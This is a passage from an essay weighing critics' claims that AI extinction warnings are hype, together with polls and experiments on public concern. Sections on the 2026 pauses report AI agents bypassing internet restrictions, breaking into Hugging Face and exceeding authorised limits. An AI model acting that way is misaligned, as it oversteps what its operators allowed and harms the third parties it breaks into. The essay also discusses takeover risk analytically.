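The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor hold a milder version of the claim. Their book *AI Snake Oil* (2024) is mainly about software meant to predict people's futures, such as whether they will commit a crime or do well in a job, and it accepts that chatbots are a real advance. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they argue that AI will transform the world over decades, because institutions take up new tools slowly. On this view, AI can progress quickly in the laboratory without becoming powerful, so results like those of 2026 don't refute their argument. The test is how quickly governments and companies hand important decisions to machines.

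### Whether doom is a sales pitch

Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined the word "criti-hype" for "criticism that both feeds and feeds on hype", a definition quoted in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026). He meant mostly outside critics who believed the companies' boasts and turned them into fears. In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus makes the same complaint about independent campaigners. He says that by insisting human-level AI was close, they gave AI companies "essentially free publicity" and may have helped persuade the White House that it had to have the technology. If Marcus is right, campaigners should choose their words more carefully, but helping the wrong people doesn't make them wrong about the danger.

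Jones and others now apply the word to the companies. They argue that a warning attracts money, because investors pay for powerful technology and a machine that could end humanity would be extremely powerful. They conclude that companies give warnings for this reason. That conclusion doesn't follow, because a company can benefit from a warning it gave for other reasons.

The more careful critics argue that the warnings benefit AI companies without claiming that they are insincere. In *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, the media scholar Michael Serazio (2026) quotes Jacob Coxon's statement that his warning was not a marketing stunt and answers that it can be alarm and advertising at once, "intentional or not". He argues that a machine that can wipe out civilisation can surely handle some work emails. In Jacobin, Richard Seymour says he doesn't doubt that Coxon and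 Evan Hubinger mean what they say. He also thinks fear gives the companies a reason to exist, since people who expect somebody to build a dangerous machine can tell themselves that they had better build it first.

Even if this version of the claim is right, the warnings could all be true. Seymour rejects them for a separate reason, which is that a language model has no more goals of its own than a thermostat does. The strength of that objection doesn't depend on whether anyone makes money from AI.

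It is unclear how well warnings of catastrophe sell AI. Serazio has studied more than seventy television commercials for AI and reports themes such as empowerment and efficiency. The ones he describes offer to organise a book club or help with a eulogy, so companies apparently prefer to leave catastrophe out of their own advertising. Some of the Britons Opinium polled said the warnings had put them off using AI.

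Investors may react differently from customers, and OpenAI and Anthropic have both been considering selling shares to the public. The Straits Times also cites research going back to the 1940s showing that speakers are more persuasive, especially to sceptics, when they admit weaknesses in their case. A warning that a product might kill the buyer is a more serious admission than those studies examined.

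The timing only partly supports the claim that the warnings are marketing. The Straits Times noted in April 2026 that talk of extinction had gone out of fashion among executives, who had moved on to lost jobs and cyberattacks. If such talk helped sell products, they had little reason to drop it. Seymour also points out that fear of extinction was part of the reason for founding OpenAI in 2015, years before the company had a chatbot to sell, though it already needed donors and staff.

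### Whether companies want favourable rules

Michael Burry, the investor who predicted the American housing crash, thinks regulation and competition do much to explain the warnings. Tom's Guide's *The guy who predicted the housing crisis is calling B.S* reports that he called the September push for a slowdown "self-serving". He argues that Chinese and open-source developers have been eroding the lead of the big American companies, and that a slowdown would protect that lead.

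This holds only if the slowdown applies to everyone, because if the leaders slow down alone, their rivals catch up. Amodei proposed giving independent evaluators deeper access to AI companies, coordination among the companies, and international agreements. Evaluators would mainly inconvenience the leaders, but leaders in any industry might enjoy coordinating with competitors. Two readers of Newport's blog argued over whether rules would make much difference. One said the cost of building these systems already keeps small companies out. The other replied that anyone with money can buy computing power, but a legal department that knows how to comply with AI rules is much harder to get.

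Critics also disagree about what AI companies supposedly gain from the warnings. A 2023 editorial in *Nature* said that frightening talk about all-powerful machines "weakens arguments for regulating the industry", whereas Burry complains that the companies want a slowdown. Both could be true if companies prefer rules about imaginary future systems to rules about the ones they sell today.

AI executives' records on particular bills are better evidence of their motives than their speeches. In 2024, California's legislature passed a bill aimed at catastrophic risks from the largest models. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, partly out of concern for the state's AI companies. If the companies had warned of catastrophe in order to get such rules, they should have welcomed the bill. Their opposition better fits another suspicion, that executives like to talk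 about regulation in general but dislike actual rules.

### What an interested speaker's word is worth

An AI executive's commercial interest is a reason to put less trust in the executive's word that AI could seek control, but it doesn't affect an argument that listeners can check for themselves. Similarly, a sensible homeowner remembers that a roofer who recommends a new roof would be paid to install it, but the roof may still leak, and the homeowner can go up and look.

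An example with made-up numbers shows how much the interest matters. Suppose a listener gives the danger a 10% chance of being real. An independent expert would warn about it nine times in ten if it were real and three times in ten if it weren't, so hearing the warning triples the odds and raises the chance to 25%. If a company would issue the same warning nine times in ten either way, its warning leaves the chance at 10%. To treat the company's warning as a sign of safety, the listener would need to think companies are more likely to warn when a danger isn't real than when it is.

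AI companies also have reasons to play down danger, including the prospect of lawsuits, frightened customers and moral objections from employees. Swoboda and colleagues observe that executives in the tobacco and energy industries have usually played down the risks of their products. The philosopher Huw Price (2024), in *Big bang, low bar*, gives the example of the space shuttle *Challenger*. Engineers at the company that supplied the booster rockets warned that the rockets' seals could fail in the cold, but managers overruled them, and seven people died. NASA's management had aimed for a one in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while engineers there put the risk at about one in 100.

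Price argues that decision-makers should ignore attacks on a whistleblower's motives unless they affect how credible the advice is. He adds that wrongly ignoring a catastrophe does far more harm than wrongly preparing for one, so the case for setting the risk aside must be much stronger than the case for taking it seriously. He suggests commercial aviation's rate of about one serious accident in 10 million flights as a crude upper limit for acceptable risk. By that standard, even a one in ten thousand chance of catastrophe is far too high.

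His rule relies on knowing who the experts are, since otherwise anyone could demand attention by inventing a large enough disaster. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* quotes Bender's complaint about "how expertise is being constructed" in the news, where she thinks people from the industry are naively believed and critics are set apart as sceptics. She has a point, because training a model teaches an engineer a lot about how models behave but not much about how governments would respond to a dangerous one. But step 2 is about how models behave, so engineers' expertise is relevant to it.

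Warnings from people who have nothing to sell are therefore valuable, because marketing can't explain them. Norbert Wiener gave his in 1960, when there was no AI industry to promote. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely, and told the BBC in September 2026 that Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% was "not unreasonable". *Bernie Sanders Falls for Mathy-Maths and Doomer Gloom* (Muldowney 2025), published in Bender and Hanna's newsletter, nevertheless refers to "AI Doomers like Hinton and others with vested industry interests". If Hinton still has a vested interest after leaving the industry, it is hard to see whose warning would count as disinterested.

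People who resign can still be biased by vanity. Prospect suggests that researchers enjoy thinking of AI as the product of their special genius, and so as uniquely dangerous. Vanity could bias Hinton as easily as money could bias an executive, but it could also bias anyone else who has taken a public position, including the critics. Both sides have financial interests too. Bender and Hanna have a book to sell, as do Yudkowsky and Soares, and in late 2025 Burry's fund disclosed options that would pay off if shares in Nvidia, which makes AI chips, fell. A listener who discounts one side's word for such reasons has to discount the other's too, and judge the arguments instead.

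The claim that the warnings are hype only partly fits people who still work at the companies. According to Fortune (2026), more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist, signed a letter in July asking the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. Fortune counts Coxon's resignation as at least the fifth notable departure or mass statement of this kind since 2023. Many of the signatories presumably own shares in their employers, so some may gain from the attention, but they were asking for their own work to slow down.

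### The 2026 pauses as evidence of motive

Actions that cost a company money are better evidence of what its leaders believe than their statements are. OpenAI took several such actions in 2026. It paused part of its training for two weeks in August (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*). In September it stopped more of the work on its most capable models (Press Trust of India, *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*). Then it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Reuters reported that the model had not reliably stayed within the limits of what it was authorised to do (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*).

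A company that wanted only to look powerful could have given interviews and released the model. Sam Altman also said that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026, because the focus on safety made it an "ill-advised moment". His statement counts against the claim that the warnings were meant to raise the share price before a sale.

Burry replies that delay gives the companies more time and strengthens the story that their technology needs extraordinary precautions. Holding back GPT-2 did make people more curious about it, which supports his view. He could be right about the effect. But if releasing a model shows greed and withholding one is clever advertising, the theory fits anything OpenAI does, so OpenAI's actions can't be evidence for it.

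A sceptic's stronger reply is that OpenAI had business reasons other than marketing for the pauses. When a carmaker recalls cars with faulty brakes at great expense, people don't take it as evidence that the company expects cars to wipe out humanity. OpenAI's agents had just broken into another company, so it had to consider lawsuits and regulators. A model that exceeds its instructions is also a bad product, whether or not it is a step towards a takeover. The pauses show that OpenAI thought the misbehaviour was serious enough to justify losing money. They are weak evidence that its leaders fear extinction, and even weaker evidence that extinction is likely.

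Outsiders also can't tell how much companies give up by pausing. Two weeks without one kind of training may be a serious sacrifice or a convenient time for maintenance. The evidence would be much stronger if a company stopped for many months while its rivals carried on, and let independent inspectors confirm that it had.

### Whether talk of doom distracts from present harms

The distraction claim is the most common of the four among academic critics. In 2023 the AI researcher Timnit Gebru called the extinction narrative a diversion by the people who had put so much money into AI companies, and questioned the credibility of people who switch from praising AI to warning about it. Jack Stilgoe, who studies science policy at University College London, argued in Prospect that basing regulation on "a future fantasy" means giving up on governing the technology that exists. The harms that concern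 these critics include biased decisions, false information, lost privacy and exploited workers. The BBC's *Why AI companies want you to be afraid of them* reports the companies' reply that safety is a top priority both now and later.

The distraction claim can be true even if the control argument is sound. A fire alarm distracts people from their work whether or not there is a fire. The claim is relevant to how much time and money the risk should get.

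Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct the claim as an argument that talk of existential risk draws attention away from present harms through four effects. According to the argument, this talk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy while they argue for regulating themselves, allows companies to steer public discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for systems that don't exist yet. For each effect, Swoboda and colleagues ask whether it happens, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would distract anyone.

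Funding for generative AI, which produces text and images, did grow almost eightfold to $25.2 billion in the year after ChatGPT's release, but the simpler explanation is that ChatGPT itself excited investors and also frightened people. Executives do dominate policy debates, but they did so in other industries without warning of extinction. Companies also still respond to present harms that embarrass them. When Google's image generator produced historically inaccurate pictures, the company's chief executive called the results unacceptable and took the feature offline.

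The legislative record is evidence against the claim. Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and other current problems in the year he vetoed the bill on catastrophic risks, and President Biden's order on AI dealt with bias, fraud and lost jobs. Swoboda and colleagues also cite research showing that public interest in AI ethics, measured by Google searches, held steady or grew as fear of extinction spread, and that organisations working on AI ethics kept their funding.

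The paper concludes that the distraction claim is largely unsupported but concedes that some trade-offs are real. Cleaning biased material out of training data, for example, may do nothing to prevent a takeover. One author works for the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, so readers have as much reason to discount his word and check the examples as they would with an executive. The examples are accurate but few, and all predate the events of 2026. A legislature has limited time in a session, and a few deepfake laws can't show what it would have passed if nobody had been talking about extinction.

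### What the experiments found

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the claim on members of the public. The two political scientists ran three online experiments with 10,800 participants in total, and preregistered their predictions before collecting any data. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

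In each experiment, one group read five news headlines, with short opening texts, about AI as a threat to humanity. A second group read about present harms and a third about benefits, while a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the writing style consistent across the groups' headlines. Participants then rated whether AI was capable of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how much impact they would have.

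The headlines about extinction made people take extinction more seriously. On a scale from 1 to 5, they raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. If the headlines had distracted people from present harms, ratings of AI's capability to cause those harms should have fallen. They rose by 0.18 points in the first experiment and 0.12 in the third, though the increase in the third could easily have been chance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests they ran.

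One result matched what the critics would predict. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a scale from 1 to 10. This result just missed the usual threshold for significance after the same allowance for the number of tests. Hoes and Gilardi had preregistered 69 hypotheses, and about three of 69 tests would look significant by chance even if no headline had any effect. In the third experiment, which was larger, the same rating was 0.11 points higher, a difference too small to distinguish from zero.

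Across all groups in the third experiment, people thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than existential ones, and more likely to cause them. But they rated the impact of the two about the same. Someone who took extinction literally would presumably rate it worse than biased hiring software, so either the scale had too little room at the top to show the difference or many participants weren't picturing the end of humanity.

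The experiments make it doubtful that reading about extinction causes people to stop caring about present harms, but they leave much of the distraction claim untested. Participants came from Prolific and gave their ratings after reading a handful of headlines, which is very different from living through weeks of alarming news. They could also rate one problem highly without lowering their rating of another, whereas a newspaper editor who puts extinction on the front page has to take something else off it. Gebru and Stilgoe are mainly worried about editors, funders and lawmakers, and the experiments did not test those groups.

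The paper's title therefore overstates its results. Emma Hoes was more careful in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, where she said discussion of long-term risk doesn't "automatically" come at the expense of present problems. A better test of the critics' real worry would compare news coverage, bills and research grants on present harms before and after September 2026.

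### Where distrust leads

Most Americans distrust the people who run AI companies, but this does not appear to lead most of them to dismiss the warnings about AI. In the September 2026 Quinnipiac University Poll, 74% had little or no trust in those people (45% none at all and 29% not so much), and only 3% had a lot. In the same sample, 73% were concerned that AI could threaten human survival.

At least 47% of Americans both distrust the companies' leaders and are concerned about survival, since the two groups, at 74% and 73%, add up to 147%. That overlap is nearly two thirds of those who distrust the leaders. The published totals don't show whether distrust makes people more or less worried.

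Distrust of AI executives can either reduce or increase concern about AI. People who think the executives are liars have a reason to disbelieve their warnings, but people who think they are reckless have a reason to fear what they are building and to want somebody else in charge of it. In the same poll, 86% of Americans supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development.

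Senator Bernie Sanders and his critics on the left show both reactions. Sanders has spent his career attacking billionaires, and he has warned that a superintelligent AI could replace humans in controlling the planet. Muldowney shares Sanders's dislike of the companies but wishes he would stop following Hinton's lead. *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole* (Bender and Hanna, 2026) is a podcast episode about a panel Sanders hosted on the subject.

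Newport thinks the companies' talk of superintelligence comes from an ideology close to religion, but he was appalled that people who believe AI could kill everyone are still building it. He called a proposed boycott of OpenAI and Anthropic "a good start" and suggested that Congress might act next.

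## Agreement without priority

People can agree with a pollster that AI might end humanity and then give it no further thought, just as many people in San Francisco expect a major earthquake and still spend their weekends choosing furniture. Lakshya Jain titled his 2026 report on one such poll "25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care".

These voters are not necessarily confused or callous. How much attention a danger deserves depends on how likely and how bad it is, but also on how soon it might come and whether paying attention would help. Someone whose rent is due on Friday can do something about it, while a voter who is terrified of AI can't vote on the issue if neither candidate has mentioned it.

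This excuse is only partly convincing. A 40-year-old American has roughly a 3% chance of dying in the next ten years from all the usual causes. Evan Hubinger puts the chance that AI kills everyone in that time above 10%, so a 40-year-old who agreed with him would think AI more than three times as likely to kill them as all those causes combined. People who believed this would surely talk about it with friends and family. Those who call the risk real but change nothing probably have a much lower figure in mind, or no figure at all.

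A low probability can still matter a great deal. PauseAI, which campaigns to pause AI development, argues in *The difficult psychology of existential risk* that a 1% chance of killing all 8 billion people should count as much as the certain death of 80 million. The arithmetic is right, but people have good reason to be wary of it. If a stranger threatened to destroy the world unless a passer-by handed over his wallet, the same calculation would favour handing it over if enough lives were at stake, however little the passer-by believed him. Philosophers call this Pascal's mugging. One comment on *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* suggests that people hear so many such claims that they stop working out the odds and ignore them all. This habit protects them from empty threats, but it also leads them to ignore a 1% risk that somebody has estimated carefully.

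### Concern and salience

Most of the polls described so far measured prompted concern, or what people say when a pollster raises the subject. Salience is how readily an issue comes to mind and how high people rank it among problems. An issue can score very high on prompted concern and close to zero on salience.

In April 2023, Rethink Priorities noticed that a recent YouGov poll had found nearly half of Americans concerned that AI might end the human race, but hadn't shown how many were actively worrying. It asked 2,444 US adults how much they worried in their daily lives about AI's negative effects. After weighting the answers to match the population, it estimated that 72% worried only a little or not at all, and fewer than 10% worried a lot. When asked to pick the most likely cause of human extinction, 42% chose nuclear war and 4% chose AI, which ranked behind pandemics and asteroids.

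People who expected AI to do more harm than good overall were especially likely to worry about it, and this expectation was more closely tied to worry than belief in extinction was. Rethink Priorities suggests that people find losing a job easier to picture than extinction and feel more able to prepare for it. It also admits that a question about harm in general may pick up more kinds of worry. The 72% has no benchmark because the poll did not ask how much people worried about anything else, and most Americans may not worry much about nuclear war either.

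In June 2025 the Seismic Foundation, a nonprofit that wants to make responsible AI a public priority, surveyed about 2,000 people each in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, report that people ranked the use of AI as a less important problem than war, climate change, mental health or unemployment. Yet 57% were concerned about AI's effect on jobs and 60% about its effect on relationships. The paper's explanation is that most people see AI as one of several forces making life harder and less stable, rather than as a problem on its own.

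A Swedish follow-up by the think tank Futurion (2026) fits this explanation. It found that Swedes considered war and terrorism, along with crime and violence, the biggest problems in society, and expected AI to make both worse. A ranking that lists AI separately will undercount this worry, because someone who fears AI will lead to war may well choose "war".

The same problem affects the best-known American measure. Gallup (2026) asks, "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" and lets people answer in their own words. The monthly results in Gallup's *Most Important Problem* have a row for the advancement of computers and technology but none for AI. From April to October 2026, that row never exceeded 1%. In October, 26% of Americans named the government and 17% the cost of living. On September 30, Quinnipiac had published its finding that 73% were concerned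 about human survival.

This pattern also appears outside the United States. When Gallup asked people in 107 countries an open question about national problems, a median of 23% named economic issues and 10% named work. Gallup's list of common answers does not include AI, though it goes as low as the media, at less than 1%.

Polls of voters in the November 2026 midterm elections gave a similar result. PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026) reports that about four in ten voters called the economy the most important issue and about three in ten chose the state of democracy. CBS News (2026) asked voters in its exit poll to pick from a list, and the same two issues came first and second.

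But AI did play a part in the elections, through the data centres it runs on. According to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026), these were a major factor for more than half of voters, and large majorities opposed having one built in their community. Most Republicans opposed them too, though they still voted for Republicans. Sherrod Brown in Ohio and Gina Hinojosa in Texas made data centres central to their campaigns, and both won. Polling earlier in the year had traced people's doubts to the effects on the environment and local resources, which have nothing to do with machines seeking control. A candidate can also promise to keep a data centre out of a particular place, but can't make a comparable promise about an AI takeover.

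Polls by Public First and Gallup together suggest that AI ranks fairly high on many people's lists of concerns but almost never comes first. Public First polled more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, and just over a third ranked AI development among their top concerns for the next five years, ahead of immigration and energy security. Zhang and Johnson, in *AI becomes a top global concern*, add that many people described scenarios in which AI "takes control". The high ranking is compatible with Gallup's results because Gallup asks for the most important problem today. Someone could name grocery prices to Gallup and still tell Public First that AI was a top concern for the years to come.

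### The message test

Trippenbach and his colleagues wanted to know which warnings about AI would get people to do something, such as sign a petition or contact their representative. On 20 and 21 October 2025 they tested 18 short messages on 1,063 Americans, recruited online and weighted by gender, age, region, education and vote in the 2024 presidential election. Three messages addressed each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk.

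Each person answered 15 questions. In each, they picked the most and least compelling of four messages chosen at random. So each person saw each message three or four times, and the whole sample saw each one about 3,500 times.

This method is called best-worst scaling, or MaxDiff. If someone shown messages A, B, C and D picks A as best and D as worst, the researcher knows that A beats the other three and that B and C both beat D. Those two choices settle five of the six possible comparisons, leaving only B against C. A simple way to score a message is to subtract the number of times people picked it as worst from the number of times they picked it as best, then divide by the number of times they saw it. The score runs from +1 to −1. The method also avoids a problem with ratings, which is that some people give everything nine out of ten.

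Messages about jobs ranked first and those about children second, and the messages about children all did about equally well. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did modestly well. People were more likely to pick messages about inequality, mental health and existential risk as the least compelling, and existential risk ranked last.

The theme ranked worst or second-worst in most groups, but fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. The results are therefore less uniform than the abstract's description of it as the lowest-performing theme "across all demographics".

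A message can get a low score of this kind and still persuade people. Every "best" comes with a "worst", so the scores always balance around zero and some theme has to come last, even if all six are persuasive. The table shows the chance that each message would get each of two imaginary readers to sign a petition.

| Message | Easily moved reader | Hard to move reader | Score from either reader |
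|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs | 80% | 80% | +1 |
| Children | 78% | 40% | 0 |
| Weapons | 76% | 30% | 0 |
| Extinction | 74% | 2% | −1 |

The extinction message works nearly as well as any other on the easily moved reader and is almost useless on the other, but the two make identical choices. The test supports the advice that a campaign with room for only one message should choose jobs over extinction, but it can't support the paper's stronger claim that extinction is "not an effective theme". Testing that claim would require a control group that read no message and a count of how many people in each group then signed something.

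Three messages are also very few to represent a theme. One of the mental health messages, about an AI therapist that made its user doubt what was real, did so badly that it pulled down the theme's average, which was about zero without it. A badly written sentence or two could have lowered the average for existential risk in the same way. The researchers kept the messages to similar lengths, which was fair in one way but probably hurt the extinction messages. Few people know why a machine would seek control, so those messages had more to explain than messages about losing a job.

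The researchers also did not observe anyone taking action, and their focus groups give a reason to doubt that the winning theme would lead to much action. Participants cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the risk to politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

Trippenbach and his colleagues already favoured a strategy before they ran the test in October. In July 2025, Seismic Foundation's *On the Razor's Edge* (2025) announced that the public was "ready to mobilize" over harms that felt personal. With that conclusion already in print, they might well have written better messages about children than about extinction without meaning to. But they believe that the existential risk is real and want governments to act on it, so they had no motive to understate people's concern about it.

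The test may also be out of date, because it was run in October 2025, when loss of control of AI had happened only in films and laboratories. Since then, OpenAI's agents have broken into Hugging Face, and employees of the leading companies have said publicly that AI could kill everyone. The original fieldwork took two days, so it would be easy to repeat with the same 18 messages, and the change in ranking would be more informative than either result alone.

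### Three psychological explanations

Trippenbach and his colleagues think that talk of extinction fails because of three habits of mind: people avoid thoughts of death, underestimate exponential growth, and struggle to engage with anything outside their own experience. They acknowledge having no direct experimental evidence that the first or third affects how people respond to warnings about AI, and they cite none for the second. Researchers have studied all three in other settings, and some of that research is much better than the rest.

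The claim about death comes from terror management theory, which holds that reminders of death make people anxious and that they respond by defending their self-esteem and the world view they grew up with. In a typical experiment, some people write about their own death while others write about a topic such as watching television, and both groups then judge an essay that criticises their country. Many studies have found that thinking about death makes people harsher towards the critic. But in Many Labs 4, a project published in 2022, more than a dozen laboratories repeated one of the classic experiments and could not reproduce the effect, even when the original researchers had helped with the design. Defenders of the theory replied that some of the laboratories had tested too few people. Because of this dispute, the theory is a weak basis for advice about AI.

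It also fits Seismic's own evidence badly. The paper's best example of a story that engaged the public is the suicide of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, after long conversations with a chatbot. Searches for "AI suicide" rose sharply in August 2025, while searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low, so people were seeking out a story about a death. In the message test, weapons of mass destruction outscored existential risk, although both themes involve mass death. The paper also credits *The Day After*, a 1983 television film that is mostly about death in a nuclear war, with changing opinion and policy.

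Much better evidence shows that people underestimate exponential growth. Suppose an AI system can do tasks that take a person one hour, and that length doubles every four months. After two years, six doublings bring it to 64 hours. Someone who saw it go from one hour to two, and expected another hour every four months, would predict seven. Even well-educated people who know about the bias make this mistake. During the first months of the coronavirus pandemic, Joris Lammers and two colleagues found that Americans underestimated how fast cases were growing, and that correcting the mistake increased support for social distancing. A similar experiment about AI progress would be simple to run.

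Still, the bias can explain only part of the pattern. It would lead people to expect dangerous machines later than they should, which may be why some doubters answer "not yet". It is less helpful in explaining the views of people who already say the danger is real, or why jobs did so well in the message test, since the fear of losing work to AI also depends on how fast AI improves. The control argument also doesn't need exponential growth, since it applies equally well to machines that people build slowly.

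The idea that people need a personal connection rests on the self-reference effect. In experiments in the 1970s, people remembered a list of adjectives better if they had judged whether each one described them than if they had judged what it meant. Many later studies have found the same effect on memory, but people who remember a message better will not necessarily rank the problem higher or write to their senator about it.

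Of the three explanations, this one best fits the message test, where jobs and children came top, but some of the details fit poorly. The people most responsive to messages about jobs and children were over 65, an age when most Americans have stopped working and their children have grown up. People without children ranked the children theme second. These people seem to have been thinking about other people's jobs and children. The results would better fit a version of the explanation in which people respond to harms they can easily picture, whoever suffers them. Messages about extinction would still do badly on that version, because the films that make a takeover easy to picture also make it look like fiction.

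PauseAI offers several more causes, including the assumption that life will go on as normal, the discomfort of changing one's beliefs, and a feeling of powerlessness. Powerlessness seems the most useful for explaining why some people agree but do nothing. Ron Theusch, the truck driver, expressed this feeling when he said he could do nothing to control AI. The group goes too far when it says that people call the warnings a conspiracy or a cult mainly because this is comforting. It has not tested this claim, and sceptics make equally untested claims about believers' motives.

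PauseAI also suggests that people keep quiet for fear of ridicule. A 2023 Rethink Priorities poll offers a rough test of this. It asked people to guess what share of Americans thought extinction by AI within ten years was at least moderately likely, on the theory that people who hide an embarrassing belief may still report it honestly in others. The median guess was 13%, while 9% said they held the belief themselves. Some people may have been holding back or may have guessed badly, but the gap is small either way. The simplest explanation for why so few people worried about extinction in 2023 is that few of them expected it soon.

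### Direct or softened messages

In *Isn’t it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, Nate Soares gives four reasons why campaigners shouldn't switch to other topics, even if people don't respond to talk of extinction. People are good at spotting someone who argues for a cause he considers secondary. Frank talk gets a better reception than campaigners expect. Measures against deepfakes or bioterrorism won't stop anyone from building a superintelligence. And there may not be time to introduce the public to the subject gradually.

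His evidence comes mostly from conversations. At one dinner, other guests concerned about AI would go no further than saying it might help Iranians with nuclear material. An elected official replied that his own worries were much bigger, and that AI could start to wipe everyone out within three years. The guests had misjudged their audience, but the official already believed in the danger, so the story doesn't show that blunt talk would have persuaded him if he had been skeptical.

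The praise for Soares's book with Eliezer Yudkowsky is somewhat better evidence, because some of it came from people with no previous connection to either author. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who had run the Pentagon's AI centre, wrote that he doubted AI was heading towards human extinction but that his doubt might reflect a failure of imagination. He called for prudent steps against the worst outcomes. His response is more interesting than the enthusiastic ones because a blunt argument persuaded a sceptic to support precautions without changing his forecast. However, when Soares and Yudkowsky sent unsolicited emails to famous people such as Barack Obama and Oprah Winfrey, few replied, and nobody knows what the others thought.

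Soares also disagrees with a friend who helped draft the California bill on catastrophic risks that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. Soares had wanted the bill to address extinction openly and include rules with real force. The friend concluded from the veto that the bill had been slightly too controversial and might have passed in a weaker form. Soares pointed to Senator Ted Cruz, who worried that regulation would put the United States behind China, and to J.D. Vance, who said it would protect established companies. In his view, politicians talked like this because they thought AI was an ordinary industry, and a bill that mostly required annual reports gave them no reason to think otherwise. He admits that the episode fits both theories. The friend later said the book's endorsements had made them slightly less certain about what politicians would accept, but still wasn't sure that a bolder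 bill would have done better.

Soares and Trippenbach are partly talking about different audiences. An official may spend an hour on the subject, ask questions and have the power to act, while the people in the message test read a sentence or two on a screen. They had no speaker whose sincerity they could judge, so the test has no bearing on Soares's point about honesty. His dinners, in turn, don't show which slogan would persuade large numbers of voters.

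Campaigners can also soften a message without lying. Soares objects to campaigners who care only about extinction but pretend to care about water use. Someone who worries about both extinction and children's safety can start with children's safety without pretending, and Soares says that job loss and bioterrorism are real problems. Campaigners can be direct without claiming certainty, too. One reader agreed with Soares about speaking confidently but rejected the claim in his book's title, and suggested saying that the risk is real and that society should do more about it. Another advised against treating the danger as obvious when talking to people who don't find it obvious, because they will feel unable to ask why anyone believes it.

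The warnings of September 2026 were extremely direct, but the public did not recoil from them the way terror management theory would predict. Three quarters of Americans told Quinnipiac they were concerned about human survival, and nearly a quarter of Britons told Opinium they had cut down on AI or given it up, which favours Soares. In support of Trippenbach, the warnings did not make AI a national priority. Gallup's October figure stayed at 1% or less, and voters in November put the economy first. Nobody can know what a month of equally prominent warnings about jobs would have achieved.

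Whether softened messages could reduce the risk of a takeover depends on the laws they lead to. Trippenbach and colleagues hope that anger over chatbots and children will produce safety tests before release, independent audits, legal liability and protection for whistleblowers, all of which would also apply to more dangerous systems. They compare this to how separate worries about clean air, wildlife and energy grew into environmental policy. They also warn that legislators might stop at age limits for chatbots, which would satisfy the public but do nothing about a machine that seeks control. Campaigns against data centres carry a similar risk, because a company can satisfy voters who don't want one in their county by building it in the next county and training the same model there.

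## Education, knowledge and use of AI

Maciej Cegłowski called the fear of superintelligence "the idea that eats smart people". Two surveys could be cited to support the opposite view, that education makes people dismiss the danger. In 2023, 70% of American voters agreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in 2024.

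That contrast is poor evidence about education, as a comparison of the two surveys shows. "Educated" is also a vague word. It can refer to years of schooling, technical knowledge of AI, familiarity with the control argument, or everyday use of AI, and a person can have any of these without the others. A retired French teacher with a doctorate may never have opened a chatbot, and a teenager who talks to one every day may have no idea how it works. David Thorstad knows the control argument very well and rejects it.

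### Years of schooling

In national polls, graduates are at least as concerned about AI as other people. In March 2026 the Quinnipiac University Poll asked 1,397 adults how concerned they were about AI. Among people with a four-year degree, 86% were very or somewhat concerned and 14% were not. Among people without one, 77% were concerned and 20% were not. Almost all of the gap was in the share who were somewhat concerned, since 39% of graduates and 38% of everyone else were very concerned.

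Graduates were also more excited about AI, by 43% to 31%. People can be both excited and concerned, as a patient would be while waiting for a risky operation that might cure them.

A poll that CBS News (2026) published in May shows a similar pattern, though it splits only white respondents by education. Graduates were more likely than non-graduates to expect AI to reduce the number of jobs (73% against 66%) and to think that AI companies want to make people's tasks easier (75% against 64%). The two groups differed by only three points on whether the companies want more power for themselves, a gap that could be due to chance.

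Part of the pattern may be that graduates are more willing to take a side. Verasight's *2025 August AI Survey* (2025) asked 1,519 adults whether they were excited about what AI could bring to their lives. It found that 35% of those with no education beyond high school were neutral, compared with 25% of graduates.

Whether graduates are more negative about AI than less educated people depends on which effect a poll asks about. In an Elon University poll about the world of 2040, graduates were more likely than people with a high school education or less to expect AI to harm privacy, elections and civility. But Research!America found that graduates were more likely to say AI benefits them. In a June 2026 poll of registered voters by the news service The Center Square, less educated people were more worried about losing their own jobs, and Columbia Gorge News reports that roughly 40% of those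 with no education beyond high school were very concerned. These results are consistent if graduates expect to benefit personally from a technology they think will harm the country.

None of these poll questions refers to human survival. A graduate who is concerned about AI may be thinking of students cheating in exams, and may find the idea of an AI takeover ridiculous. The polls are evidence against the broad claim that education makes people complacent about AI, but they don't show whether it makes people more likely to reject the argument that AI could seek control.

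### The Harvard undergraduates

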